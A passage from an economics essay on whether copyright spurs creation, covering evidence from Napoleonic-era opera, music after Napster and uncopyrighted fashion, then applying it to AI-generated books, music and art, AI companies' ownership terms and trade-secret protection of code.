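Without copyright, copies of existing works are cheap and anyone can reuse them, but an author who expects rivals to copy a new novel straight away may decide not to write it. The argument for copyright is therefore strongest for new works. It is also hardest to test there, because nobody can count the novels that people decided not to write. Economists have studied places where protection changed for reasons unrelated to the art, and legal scholars have studied an industry that largely does without it.

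### Italian opera under Napoleon

In an Italian state without copyright, a composer could sell a new opera to the theatre that first staged it. If it succeeded, other theatres could get hold of the score and perform it without paying the composer. Copyright let the composer charge those theatres too.

Italy was a collection of separate states when Napoleon invaded, and some of them gained copyright through French rule while others did not. The timing depended on his military victories, which were unrelated to how well local opera houses were doing. In *Copyrights and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) compared how opera production changed in states with and without copyright, as Li and colleagues did with British book prices. A rise in opera's popularity across all of Italy therefore couldn't explain the result.

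"Copyrights and Creativity: Evidence from Italian Opera in the Napoleonic Age" found that Italian states produced significantly more new operas after adopting copyright. The new operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and by how long they lasted.

The improvement in quality makes sense because copyright made a hit more profitable for its composer. Suppose each theatre would pay 500 lire for the right to stage an opera. Without copyright, the composer receives 500 lire from the first theatre, whether the opera flops or goes on to 20 others. With copyright, the hit brings in 10,500 lire, so it is worth spending another few months on the score.

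The estimate could still overstate the effect, because composers could move. If a composer who writes one opera a year moves from a state without copyright to a state with it, the gap between the two states widens by two operas a year, but Italy as a whole produces no more. French rule also brought other reforms, and any that helped theatres would inflate the estimate too, unless the states without copyright also had them.

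Longer copyright did much less. Giorcelli and Moser found no benefits from extending it beyond the composer's life, and an example shows why. Suppose an opera earns $1,000 a year for the 40 years until its composer dies, and an extension adds 20 more years. At an interest rate of 5%, the first 40 years are worth about $17,200 on the day she finishes the score. The extra 20 years add only about $1,800, and only if theatres still want the opera by then, which is rare. The public still pays for those years. Li and colleagues found that book prices rose by roughly half when Britain lengthened copyright in 1814.

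### Music after Napster

While opera gained copyright protection, copyright in recorded music became much harder to enforce in 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster let people download almost any song without paying. American record companies' revenue had grown for most of the twentieth century, but it then fell by more than half, after inflation, in under 20 years. According to Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, most scholars who have studied the decline blame unpaid copying for most of it.

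The supply of new songs grew, though it should have shrunk if musicians and record companies needed that revenue to make them. The online database MusicBrainz lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007. Other sources give different totals, but all show an increase after 2000.

A large increase in bad songs would produce the same numbers, so Waldfogel (2012) also measured quality in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*. He first combined a few dozen critics' lists of the best music, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums of all time, into an index of how many acclaimed releases came out each year from 1960 to 2008. The index had been falling in the late 1990s but levelled off after Napster.

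He then looked at what people listened to and bought. Songs lose listeners as they get older, so a fair comparison has to allow for age. Suppose songs from 1999 got 2% of radio play in 2004, and songs from 2003 got 3% in 2008. Both groups were five years old, so the songs from 2003 seem to have been more appealing. Waldfogel made this comparison with radio play from 2004 to 2008, and again with the gold and platinum awards that albums get for selling at least half a million copies. Both measures rose sharply for music released after 1999.

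These measures describe a year's music as a whole, not the typical song. If three times as many people release songs and radio stations pick out the best, the index can go up while the average song gets worse. Most listeners would still be better off, since they never hear the average song. A more serious problem is that the radio index would also rise if stations' preference for recent music grew between 2004 and 2008. The sales awards are more reliable here because they reflect about four decades of buying.

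Supply most likely held up because making and selling music became much cheaper. The record companies' international trade body estimated in 2010 that releasing a new artist's album in the traditional way cost $1 million. By then a musician could record a passable song with a cheap microphone and a computer and put it on Apple's iTunes store for about $10.

Suppose a record company expects a new band's album to bring in $1.2 million and cost $1 million. Piracy halves the revenue, so the company drops the band. But the band can now record the album at home for $5,000, so they release it themselves and need only $5,000 in sales to cover the cost.

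The band's music would also have come out without the piracy, and the band would have earned more. Waldfogel's evidence therefore shows that cheaper production outweighed weaker protection, but not that weaker protection did no harm. Nobody knows how much more music people would have made if they had had the new technology and still earned what they did before piracy.

Books, films and television help to separate the two causes. Production costs fell in these industries too, but revenue didn't collapse as it had in music. The table shows Waldfogel's figures for the growth in new works and the share of successful works that came from outside traditional companies such as the major record labels and Hollywood studios.

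| | New works | Successes from outside the traditional companies |
|---|---|---|
| Music | Roughly tripled, 2000 to 2010 | 12% to 35% of top-selling albums, 2000 to 2010 |
| American feature films | 1,200 to nearly 3,000 a year, 2000 to 2010 | 20% to about 40% of cinema and DVD revenue, 2000 to 2012 |
| Self-published books | 85,000 to almost 400,000 a year, 2008 to 2012 | None to over 10% of bestsellers, 2007 to 2014 |
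| American television series | 100 to over 250 a year, 2000 to about 2015 | Under 10% to about 75% of top-rated shows, 1970 to 2010 |

All four boomed, although only music had lost most of its revenue. This suggests that falling costs caused the booms, and it doesn't support the idea that piracy itself made musicians more productive.

Napster also weakened copyright without abolishing it. iTunes and later Spotify still had to pay for the songs they offered, and record companies kept collecting billions of dollars a year. A musician with no copyright would be worse off, because a streaming service could offer her songs and keep all the money.

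Some of the growth may have been temporary. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel suggested that writers could have been publishing a backlog of books they had been unable to publish before. He also said that Netflix and Amazon were competing to become the main place where people watch television, with Netflix alone spending $6 billion on programmes in a year. He thought spending might fall once that competition ended.

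### Extra flops and extra hits

The number of new songs released each year tripled between 2000 and 2008, so about two-thirds of those released in 2008 might never have appeared if costs had not fallen. Whether listeners gained much from them depends on how well record companies can predict hits.

Suppose nine bands each record an album. One album is worth $900,000 to listeners, two are worth $100,000 each and the other six are worth $10,000 each. Before costs fall, a record company can release only three. If it can tell which are best, it releases the top three, worth $1.1 million together. When costs fall and all nine come out, listeners gain the six weakest albums, worth $60,000 together.

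If the company can't tell the albums apart and picks three at random, those three are worth on average a third of the total, or about $387,000. Releasing all nine then adds about $773,000, almost 13 times as much as before. The six extra albums include four flops on average, but they have a two-in-three chance of including the big hit.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, tried to measure this effect in real music. They used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much listeners valued each song, allowing for the listeners that a new song takes from others. They also estimated how much success could have been predicted for each song before its release. To represent the third of songs that would have existed if costs had stayed high, they could choose either the songs that turned out best, as a company with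 perfect foresight would, or the songs that had looked most promising.

Tripling the number of songs benefited listeners nearly 20 times as much under the second method as under the first. When the economists also counted the costs and revenue of the people who made the songs, the ratio was still more than ten. Changing the assumptions about demand hardly affected these ratios, but they depend heavily on how well the industry can forecast, which is hard to determine. If record companies know things about a band that don't appear in sales data, they predict better than the economists assumed, and the true ratios are lower.

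Aguiar and Waldfogel also leave out the time people spend finding good songs, which matters more as the number of songs grows. Waldfogel gives a reason to think this search time may have fallen. A radio station with 100,000 listeners that tests a song by playing it ten times uses a million listens. A streaming service can test the song on a few hundred people who enjoy similar music. The rising share of successful albums from independent labels also suggests that listeners were finding music the major labels had passed over.

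### Clothes that anyone may copy

American copyright law has never covered the design of clothes, and copying is an old problem in the trade. *Faster Fashion* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2021) quotes an observer who complained in 1916 that a design could cost thousands of dollars to create and that copies appeared within 48 hours. He wrote that the only answer was to bring out so many new designs so quickly that "competitors would lag behind".

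Raustiala and Sprigman had set out their explanation for fashion's survival 15 years earlier, in *The Piracy Paradox* (2006). They argued that people buy fashionable clothes partly for status, and that copying uses that status up. Suppose a designer's coat sells for $2,000 in September to people who want to stand out. By December, shops are selling an $80 version and many people are wearing it. The September buyers now want something else, and the designer has it ready. On this account, copying gives designers more reason to create.

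*The Piracy Paradox Revisited*, a follow-up by the same two law professors, reports that fashion companies bring out thousands of new designs every season in an American market worth nearly $200 billion a year. The professors say they are "not disinterested bystanders" in the debate over whether copyright should cover fashion designs.

The size of the American fashion industry shows that people will create without copyright, but not that they create as much as they would with it. Opera could be compared with and without copyright, but there is no American fashion industry with copyright to compare. A count of new designs may also overstate the benefit to the public. If someone replaces a September coat in December only because too many other people have one, the seller gains a sale, but the buyer pays for a new coat while the old one is still as warm and handsome as ever.

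Designers also have other kinds of protection. Trademark law stops a rival from sewing the designer's name into the $80 coat, and many of the people who pay $2,000 are paying for the name. Even to make a perfect copy, a rival has to buy cloth and pay people to sew it. For a time designers tried to control copying among themselves through a cartel called the Fashion Originators' Guild, and copying became unrestrained after it fell. Their effort suggests that at least some of them didn't believe copying was good for business.

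### How long a head start has to last

The findings on opera, music and fashion seem to disagree, but the works differ in how much they cost to make and how fast people can copy them. The U.S. Copyright Office's volume edited by Lutes notes that whether a creator ever recovers the fixed cost depends on the speed at which copiers bring the price down. Without copyright, and with no other income from the work, a creator breaks even if:

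profit per week × weeks before copies take over ≥ cost of making the work

A dress that costs $10,000 to design and brings in $5,000 a week needs a two-week head start over copies to recover its design cost. A film that costs $50 million and brings in $5 million a week needs ten weeks. A song recorded at home for $200 may need only a few days, and the musician may not mind if she never gets the $200 back.

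An opera took a composer a long time to write, and most of the money from a hit came from later performances, the income that copying reduced. Copyright made a clear difference in opera. In recorded music, copying became almost instant, but songs became so much cheaper to make that a short head start or a modest number of paying fans was enough to make recording worthwhile. Fashion designs were copied quickly even in 1916, so a head start alone can't explain why designers kept working. The designer's name and buyers' appetite for novelty must also have mattered.

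Protection therefore matters most when a work is costly to make and quick to copy, and its maker has nothing else to sell alongside it. This is an interpretation of three very different cases, and no study has tested it by varying cost and copying speed within one industry. But it fits the theory and explains why Waldfogel's result and Giorcelli and Moser's can both be right.

Strong copyright can also make new works more expensive to create because, as Lutes points out, creators use existing works as raw material, and copyright can raise the price of those works. That would help explain why copyright for a composer's lifetime encouraged new operas, while extending it past the composer's death did not.

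### AI output and the people it competes with

Most AI-generated pictures, songs and stories are at the cheap end of this range. Others can copy them instantly, but creators have so little cost to recover that they will keep making them without copyright. Music after Napster is good evidence for this, since AI cuts the cost of a song even further than home recording did.

The opera results are a better guide to expensive AI works, such as a long animated film that takes a team a year to generate, select and edit. Copying a film file is much quicker than staging an opera from a copied score, so the team gets almost no head start. We should expect fewer such films unless teams can own enough of the film through their own creative work, or sell something else with it. If a government protected these works, the opera results suggest that a very long term would add little, but they don't show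 that the two to ten years some respondents proposed to the British government would be enough.

Cheap AI generation also gives the public many more chances at an unexpected hit, though perhaps not in proportion to the number of works generated. The nine albums in the earlier example came from nine different bands. If people generate nine albums with the same AI model and similar prompts, the albums may be so alike that they succeed or fail together, in which case the eight extra albums add very little to the chance of a hit.

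Human creators keep their copyright, but it doesn't stop anyone from offering a free AI story to the same readers. Suppose a novelist needs to earn $40,000 from a book to justify the time she spends writing it, and she expects to earn $50,000. If AI stories halve her sales, she will earn only $25,000, which is too little to make the book worth writing. Musicians suffered a similar loss after Napster, but their recording costs fell at the same time. A novelist who writes every sentence herself has no such saving. Using AI to write faster would lower her costs, but she may not own the passages it writes.

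Some people would write novels even if protection were weak. Lutes suggests that a recording artist may care more about control of her work and its artistic integrity, while her record label responds more to money. If so, a fall in income would first affect works that need a company's investment and people who can't afford to create in their spare time.

From 1790 the United States gave its own citizens copyright, but until 1891 it treated foreigners' work as public domain, so protected American authors competed with unowned foreign books. An American publisher could print a new Dickens novel without paying Dickens, but had to pay an American novelist. Khan (2004, *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*) studied copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and a major publisher's accounts, and concluded that the country as a whole benefited from the piracy.

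That conclusion should reassure readers more than writers. If two million readers each saved 50 cents on a British novel, their $1 million gain would outweigh the loss to 500 American novelists who each earned $1,000 less. American piracy took only part of Dickens's income, and he still had copyright and paying customers at home, so he had good reason to keep writing. AI output is even cheaper and doesn't depend on paying customers anywhere, so human authors can't count on the supply of free competing work to shrink.

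## Do these findings carry over to AI output?

The studies of old novels, science books and photographs covered works that already existed, so their findings on price and reuse apply to AI works that people have already made. Only the evidence from opera, music and fashion is relevant to whether people will make more.

Most of the older studies also looked at works that people still wanted. Reimers and Liebowitz started from lists of bestsellers, and American publishers chose which German science books to reprint. Suppose free access to a lasting novel is worth $10,000 a year to readers. Applying that figure to 1,000 AI stories would give a gain of $10 million a year, but if readers want only two of the stories, the gain is $20,000.

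A publisher who wants to sell a novel from 1922 has to reprint an existing one, but someone who likes an AI picture can generate a similar one instead of copying it. If a teacher values her time at $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to generate a drawing of a Roman drain, free use of somebody else's drawing saves her at most $5. That is far less than the $105 to $117 licence fees that Heald and colleagues used to value free photographs on Wikipedia. However, a generated picture can't replace a photograph that records something. An image generator can produce a man in an old baseball uniform, but the result isn't evidence of what Brooks Robinson looked like.

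Often, only the person who made an AI picture knows enough to say whether others may copy it.

### When it pays to hide the AI

Reimers and Waldfogel, in their chapter of the volume that Lutes edited, point out that the American system relies on self-reporting. Anyone who registers a work must say which parts an AI system made. The U.S. Copyright Office cannot tell those parts from the rest, according to Brookings' *AI and the visual arts*. An applicant therefore has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of getting caught hiding AI use, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, is greater than the value of the copyright.

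Suppose copyright in a picture is worth $2,000 to a design studio, which would lose it by disclosing that it used AI. If the studio hides its use of AI and somebody proves it, the studio loses the copyright and pays $8,000 in penalties and legal fees, a total loss of $10,000. The expected loss is $500 if the chance of getting caught is 5%, so the studio hides its use of AI, but at 30% it is $3,000 and the studio discloses. The studio switches at 20%, where the expected loss equals the value of the copyright. If the chance stays at 5%, the total loss has to exceed $40,000 before the studio is better off disclosing, which is harsh for a picture worth $2,000, and no penalty is large enough if nobody can ever detect the AI use.

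The real chance is probably low for most pictures, because nobody investigates them without a reason, such as a lawsuit or Jason Allen's prize. Many sellers don't have to lie. A studio can put its name on a picture without registering it, say nothing about AI and expect most people not to copy it. In that case, refusing copyright to AI output changes very little.

Book sellers seem to behave this way. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 e-books on sale at Amazon, nearly all of them self-published genre fiction. The detector found AI text in 37% of them, and none of those books carried an AI disclosure. Hiding AI use carries some risk. In 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

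Better detectors would raise that risk. In tests, the latest version of the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. The head of the French streaming service Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). But detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews.

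Small error rates also add up over a long book. Chakrabarty and colleagues split each book into passages and count it as free of AI only if Pangram flags none of them. If a novel has 200 passages and Pangram wrongly flags 0.04% of passages, about 8% of entirely human novels will get at least one false flag, so a single flagged passage would be a poor reason to deny someone copyright. False flags hardly affect the books they classify as having substantial AI text, because Pangram flags more than a quarter of the passages in those books.

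Even a perfect detector wouldn't settle who owns a work. It could show that a machine produced the words, but not whether a person selected and arranged them creatively. Reimers and Waldfogel don't expect anyone to find a clear line between AI-generated and AI-assisted works. The Copyright Office decides case by case, so even honest applicants can't be sure what they own.

Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that courts could ask for records of the creative process if detection fails. Such records have already mattered in China, where a court ruled against the creator of an AI image who had not supplied them, according to MLex's *AI copyright dispute in China tests burden of proof for creators* (2025). Requiring records would help people who save their drafts and prompts, but it would catch fewer cheats as AI improves, because a system that can write a novel can also write convincing early drafts.

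### What happened to prices after the 2023 ruling

The most direct evidence on unowned AI output comes from freelance platforms, where customers hire people to make pictures. Li, Cheah and Kim studied these platforms in *AI art in the gig economy* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2025). Yang and Zhang report that prices for AI art projects on major platforms fell by about 32% after a US district court ruled that AI-generated art could not be copyrighted.

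Freelancers charge for making a new picture, whereas the studies of old books measured the price of a copy. The fall in freelancers' prices after the ruling could therefore show how much customers value owning what they commission. If a picture cost $100 before the ruling and $68 after it, ownership may have been worth $32 to the customer. This would fit the argument by de Rassenfosse and colleagues that customers pay less for AI output when rivals can copy it.

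The fall is surprisingly large for such a narrow ruling. Freelancers could still own the changes they made to an AI image, but some customers may have read the headlines and concluded that they could own nothing.

Better AI tools can also push prices down without a court ruling. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied a leading Chinese art platform after a powerful image generator leaked. Prices fell 64%, and the number of orders rose 121%.

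The number of orders helps separate the two explanations. If pictures become cheaper to make, freelancers cut their prices and customers order more, as they did in China. If customers want AI pictures less because they can't own them, prices and orders both fall. Yang and Zhang cite only the change in price, which fits either explanation and doesn't show whether freelancers left the market.

Comparing AI art with human-made art would remove influences that affect both kinds, but it could overstate how far the ruling lowered AI art prices. Customers who need to own their pictures may switch to human artists and push up those artists' prices. Suppose the ruling causes the price of an AI project to fall from $100 to $85 and the price of a human project to rise from $200 to $230. The two changes differ by 30 percentage points, but half of that difference comes from the 15% rise in human artists'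 prices.

Chinese courts could in principle provide the opposite test, because some have granted copyright in AI pictures. In the Changshu case, the court relied on how the user had written prompts and modified a Midjourney image, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The court awarded the user 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for losses and expenses. But a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, refused to protect AI images, according to PYMNTS's *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (2025).

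No economist appears to have published an estimate of how the Chinese rulings affected prices or output. Making one would be difficult because the rulings conflict and don't bind later courts, so there is no clear date on which sellers' rights changed. An award of $1,400 is also unlikely to persuade many companies to invest in AI pictures.

### AI music on Deezer

If people needed copyright as an incentive to make AI works, we should see few such works without it. In early 2025, Deezer was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The table shows Deezer's figures for 2026. The January and April figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the July figures come from RTL and from Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*.

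| 2026 | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Other new tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July | 90,000 | Over 50% | Under 90,000 |

Uploads of AI music grew by half in six months, while uploads of other music changed little, though the published figures are too rounded to rule out a small decline. By October, Deezer's detection tool had identified more than 42 million AI tracks, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

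Few people choose to listen to AI tracks. ChannelNews reports that they get 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and that the company flags up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent and doesn't pay for them. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on the service.

Streaming services generally share out money according to how often each track is played, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and use software to play them. Because his income comes from fake plays, he doesn't care whether anyone copies the songs, and copyright wouldn't affect his decision to make them. His uploads therefore aren't evidence about whether musicians need copyright. Deezer's fraud figure covers plays, not tracks, so it doesn't show how many of the 90,000 daily uploads come from fraudsters.

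The low listening figures do not prove that AI songs are bad either, because Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so they get much less exposure than other music. Belfiore reports that the company also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

Listeners often don't know that they have AI songs in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's internal data suggest that 57% of people have some. If both figures described the same group, at least 31% of its members would have AI music without realising it. One AI song among 500 others may be enough to count, so they may listen to very little of it.

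### Three times as many books

Books give a better picture of what people do with AI works once they are on sale. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted about 100,000 new e-books a month on Amazon from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. According to the data blog FlowingData, Amazon said its own figures didn't show that much growth but wouldn't share them.

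The two economists later ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. They found almost no AI text in books released up to 2022. The share with AI text rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). If 60% of 300,000 new books contain AI text, the other 120,000 are close to the old monthly total. So AI books seem to account for most of the growth, and they have mostly added to other books rather than replaced them.

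This growth did not show up in official counts at first. American copyright registrations for books and similar texts were 152,000 in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, with no sign of an AI boom in between. The number of new ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. ISBNs for self-published books then rose by 38.7% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million, according to figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

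The registration figures are good evidence about incentives. American authors generally have to register before suing, and most people who sell AI books don't register, so they are evidently not preparing to sue anyone. Self-published authors often skipped registration before AI too, which suggests that many of them never relied much on copyright.

### Are the extra books any good?

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated a book's readership from the number of people who rated it, adjusting for the book's age. By that measure, the average new book has become less popular. Some of the most productive new authors have almost no readers. One had 456 titles in the data, with 37 ratings in total.

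Readers can have more good books to choose from even if the average book gets worse. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new books used to be worth reading. If there are now 3,000 new books and only 50 out of every 1,000 are worth reading, readers have 150 good ones instead of 100.

Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern when they ranked each month's new books within categories such as travel or romance. The top 100 were no more popular than before AI, but the next thousand or so were more popular than books at the same ranks had been.

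Reimers and Waldfogel's first estimate of how much readers gain from AI books was much higher than their later ones. In January 2026, they calculated that AI could eventually raise readers' total gain from books by between a quarter and a half. By May, their estimate was about 5% for the growth in releases so far and 10% if releases stayed at their peak, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Without the growth in the number of books, the drop in average quality would have reduced readers' gain by 13%. Another version of their paper put the gain from AI books at 7% in 2025, and in the latest version they write that AI books raised readers' gain "only modestly".

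Even the modest estimate of the gain may be too high. In the kind of model the paper uses, adding a book can never make readers worse off, however bad it is, but a reader can waste an evening on a useless AI travel guide. The latest version of the paper is titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. It replaces "quality" with "usage", which better describes what a count of ratings measures.

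The latest version attributes most of the gap in readership between AI books and other books to differences between their authors, so AI isn't necessarily making books worse. Authors who had sold little before were much more likely to start using AI. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Chakrabarty and colleagues have sales figures from a major publisher, which measure demand more directly than ratings do. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the titles in their sample and 12.1% of the copies sold. Such a book therefore sold about half as many copies on average as a book with no AI text, and was less than half as likely to reach the top 5% of sellers. But these books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to roughly 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

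These results look better for AI than Reimers and Waldfogel's, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with almost no sales. They studied genre fiction published since January 2023, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel covered all kinds of e-books.

Their growth figure is also easy to misread. The total number of books released in their sample grew 38-fold by early 2026, but that total is cumulative, counted from zero in January 2023. Even if publishers had released the same number of books every quarter, it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters. The 38-fold growth means the average quarter brought about three times as many books as the first.

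A few AI books made a lot of money. The most successful one with substantial AI text brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000. Even after Amazon takes its share, that is more than enough to cover the cost of generating and editing a novel. For books like these, it is hard to argue that people would write with AI only if the law guaranteed full copyright.

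Sales don't measure originality, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. One example from an AI book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These rare phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the 50 top-earning books with none and 19% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

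Most of the gap between the AI bestsellers and the prize novels therefore also exists without AI. Popular romances and thrillers reuse more language than prize novels, whether a person or an AI writes them. Shared phrases don't prove that a book copied a particular earlier book, but the result somewhat supports the worry that cheap AI works will be formulaic.

### Do these works really lack protection?

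The growth in AI books is weaker evidence of what happens without copyright than it appears. A rival who wanted to reprint the $643,000 novel would have to know that AI wrote part of it, which the book doesn't disclose, and which part. A book can be classed as having substantial AI text when the detector flagged only 30% of its passages, and a person may own the rest. If the rival guessed wrong, he could owe the author damages. The author therefore has much of copyright's practical protection, even if she couldn't win a lawsuit over the AI passages.

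AI music on Deezer is closer to a real test, because the service labels fully AI-generated tracks. A copier can see which recordings are probably free to take, although a person may still own the lyrics. Uploads of these tracks kept growing despite the labels. But musicians commonly send the same recording to many services, and according to ChannelNews, Deezer claims to be one of the few that clearly label AI music. A musician who expects to earn money elsewhere has little reason to worry about Deezer's labels.

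In the Deezer survey, 80% of people wanted labels on all AI music, including songs that people made with some help from AI. Listeners could use the labels to learn what they are hearing, but copiers could also use them to find material that nobody owns. Suppose an AI novel earns $20,000 a month and has to carry a label identifying its AI passages. If those passages make up nearly the whole book, a rival could publish a cheaper edition within days. The author would lose the practical protection she had from not disclosing her use of AI, even though copyright law had not changed.

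The upload counts also don't measure works that nobody made. A song that costs 10 cents to generate counts as much as one that costs $10,000, so there could be a shortage of expensive songs even with 90,000 new tracks a day. The most popular books are better evidence, and AI had made no clear difference to them by late 2025. Perhaps too few people were willing to put months of editing and a large advertising budget into a novel they might not own. Or perhaps AI couldn't yet help people write a better bestseller. These studies don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

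## How do companies earn money from output that anyone may copy?

A novelist who uses AI can deter copiers by not revealing which passages the AI wrote. A company that advertises its AI can't do that, so it has to sell something a copier can't supply, such as access to a model, ongoing updates or a promise to pay the customer's legal bills.

### Charging for generation

The developer of a hosted model charges for access, so it gives up very little by handing its rights in the output to the customer.

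Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users own what ChatGPT produces, and OpenAI transfers to them all its rights in the output, "if any". If nobody has copyright in a poem, OpenAI has nothing to transfer, and the user gets only an assurance that OpenAI won't claim the poem for itself. Other users may receive similar output, which the transfer doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same transfer clause for companies.

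Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) give users ownership of their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law". But a company with more than $1 million in annual revenue has to buy a Pro or Mega plan to own its images. By default, anyone can see and remix a user's images. Pro and Mega include a stealth mode, in which Midjourney tries not to publish them. A large company is therefore paying partly for privacy, which is useful whether or not copyright covers the images.

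The music generator Suno charges users to download songs. The table shows its prices and download limits in late November 2026, according to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide.

| Plan | Price per month | Song downloads per month | Price per download (calculated) | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 0 | – | No |
| Pro | $10 | 20 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Premier | $30 | 60 | $0.50 | Yes |
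| Platinum | $120 | 120 | $1.00 | Yes |

Subscribers may sell only songs they downloaded within their allowance, and they may not get around the limit by recording a song as it plays. These rules are contract terms, so they bind the subscriber even if nobody has copyright in the song. They don't bind a stranger who hears the song on Spotify and copies it, because he never agreed to them.

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) gives a different reason for the limits, which is to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. That is the company's own account, and Suno also sells extra downloads to people who run out. (It said that Premier subscribers who use its editing software, Suno Studio, would have no limit.)

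Suno has changed its position on who owns the songs its users make. After a deal with Warner Music in November 2025, it told paying users that they "generally are not considered the owner of the songs", according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. The terms in force since September 2026 transfer Suno's rights in a song to Pro and Premier subscribers, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, but Suno doesn't promise that any copyright exists.

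Sacra's investment analysis *Suno Leads on Commercial Ownership* argues that ownership gives Suno an advantage over its rival Udio, which gave up user ownership when it settled a lawsuit with Universal. This is an analyst's opinion. Subscriber numbers from before and after each change in Suno's wording would be a much better test of whether customers pay less for output they can't own, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues predict.

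AI companies also sell legal cover. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the company responsible if someone sues a customer of its paid programming interface over output that infringes their rights, unless the customer knew or should have known of the problem. If a business has a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $100,000 claim over its AI pictures, this cover is worth about $200 a year to it. Someone who copies the pictures from its website doesn't get the cover. Picture agencies sell free photographs in much the same way.

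### Adding work that a person can own

A company can also have people contribute enough to the work that part of it can be owned. Terms.Law advises musicians to write their own lyrics, record live instruments over the AI track or compose the melody themselves. If a songwriter writes only the lyrics, a rival can still copy the tune and add new words, so this method works best when the human part is what people want to copy.

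Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that software companies are documenting what their engineers contribute and keeping people involved in high-value projects. Vibe coding means having an AI system write a program from a description. The companies' approach fits the prediction by Cuntz and colleagues that producers of expensive works will keep hiring people for the parts they want to own.

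Evren explains in *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* that the short notes programmers attach to each code change can be evidence of authorship. A note recording that the programmer restructured the AI's design, rejected its first approach and rewrote the error handling is such evidence, but one that reads "Add rate limiting module" is not. Evren thinks a programmer probably owns code that she substantially redirected, but not code that she accepted unchanged. As of spring 2026, no court had applied the human-author rule to code from an AI coding tool.

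The records can be useful even without a lawsuit. According to Evren, investors and acquirers already ask about AI-written code before closing a deal. A software company that can't say who wrote its product may have to accept a lower price.

### Keeping the output private

A company can keep others from copying its code by running the program on its own servers, so that customers get the results without receiving the code. If someone steals the code, the company can sue under trade secret law, which doesn't require a human author. The company only has to show that the code is valuable because others don't know it, and that it took reasonable steps to keep the code secret.

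Lawyers interviewed in *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) said that an engineer who pastes code into a public chatbot may destroy the company's claim that the code was secret. A rival's expert witness could also prompt a chatbot, get nearly identical code and tell the court that there was never much of a secret.

A leak can end the secrecy. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The company sent notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners demand that websites remove copies. In response, the code-sharing site GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies, according to Freire in *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*.

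It isn't clear that Anthropic owned the code it was protecting. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from Claude, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026). The blog cautions that Claude may not have written all 512,000 lines. No court had to decide who owned the code, because the sender of a removal notice only has to declare under penalty of perjury that it owns the copyright or acts for the owner.

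The notices also came too late to stop imitation. According to Evren, a developer used an AI tool to rewrite the whole program in another programming language within hours, and his version received 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in a day.

Secrecy protects only products that customers can use without seeing how they work. It doesn't help a songwriter, who earns nothing until people hear the song.

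### Speed, names and audiences

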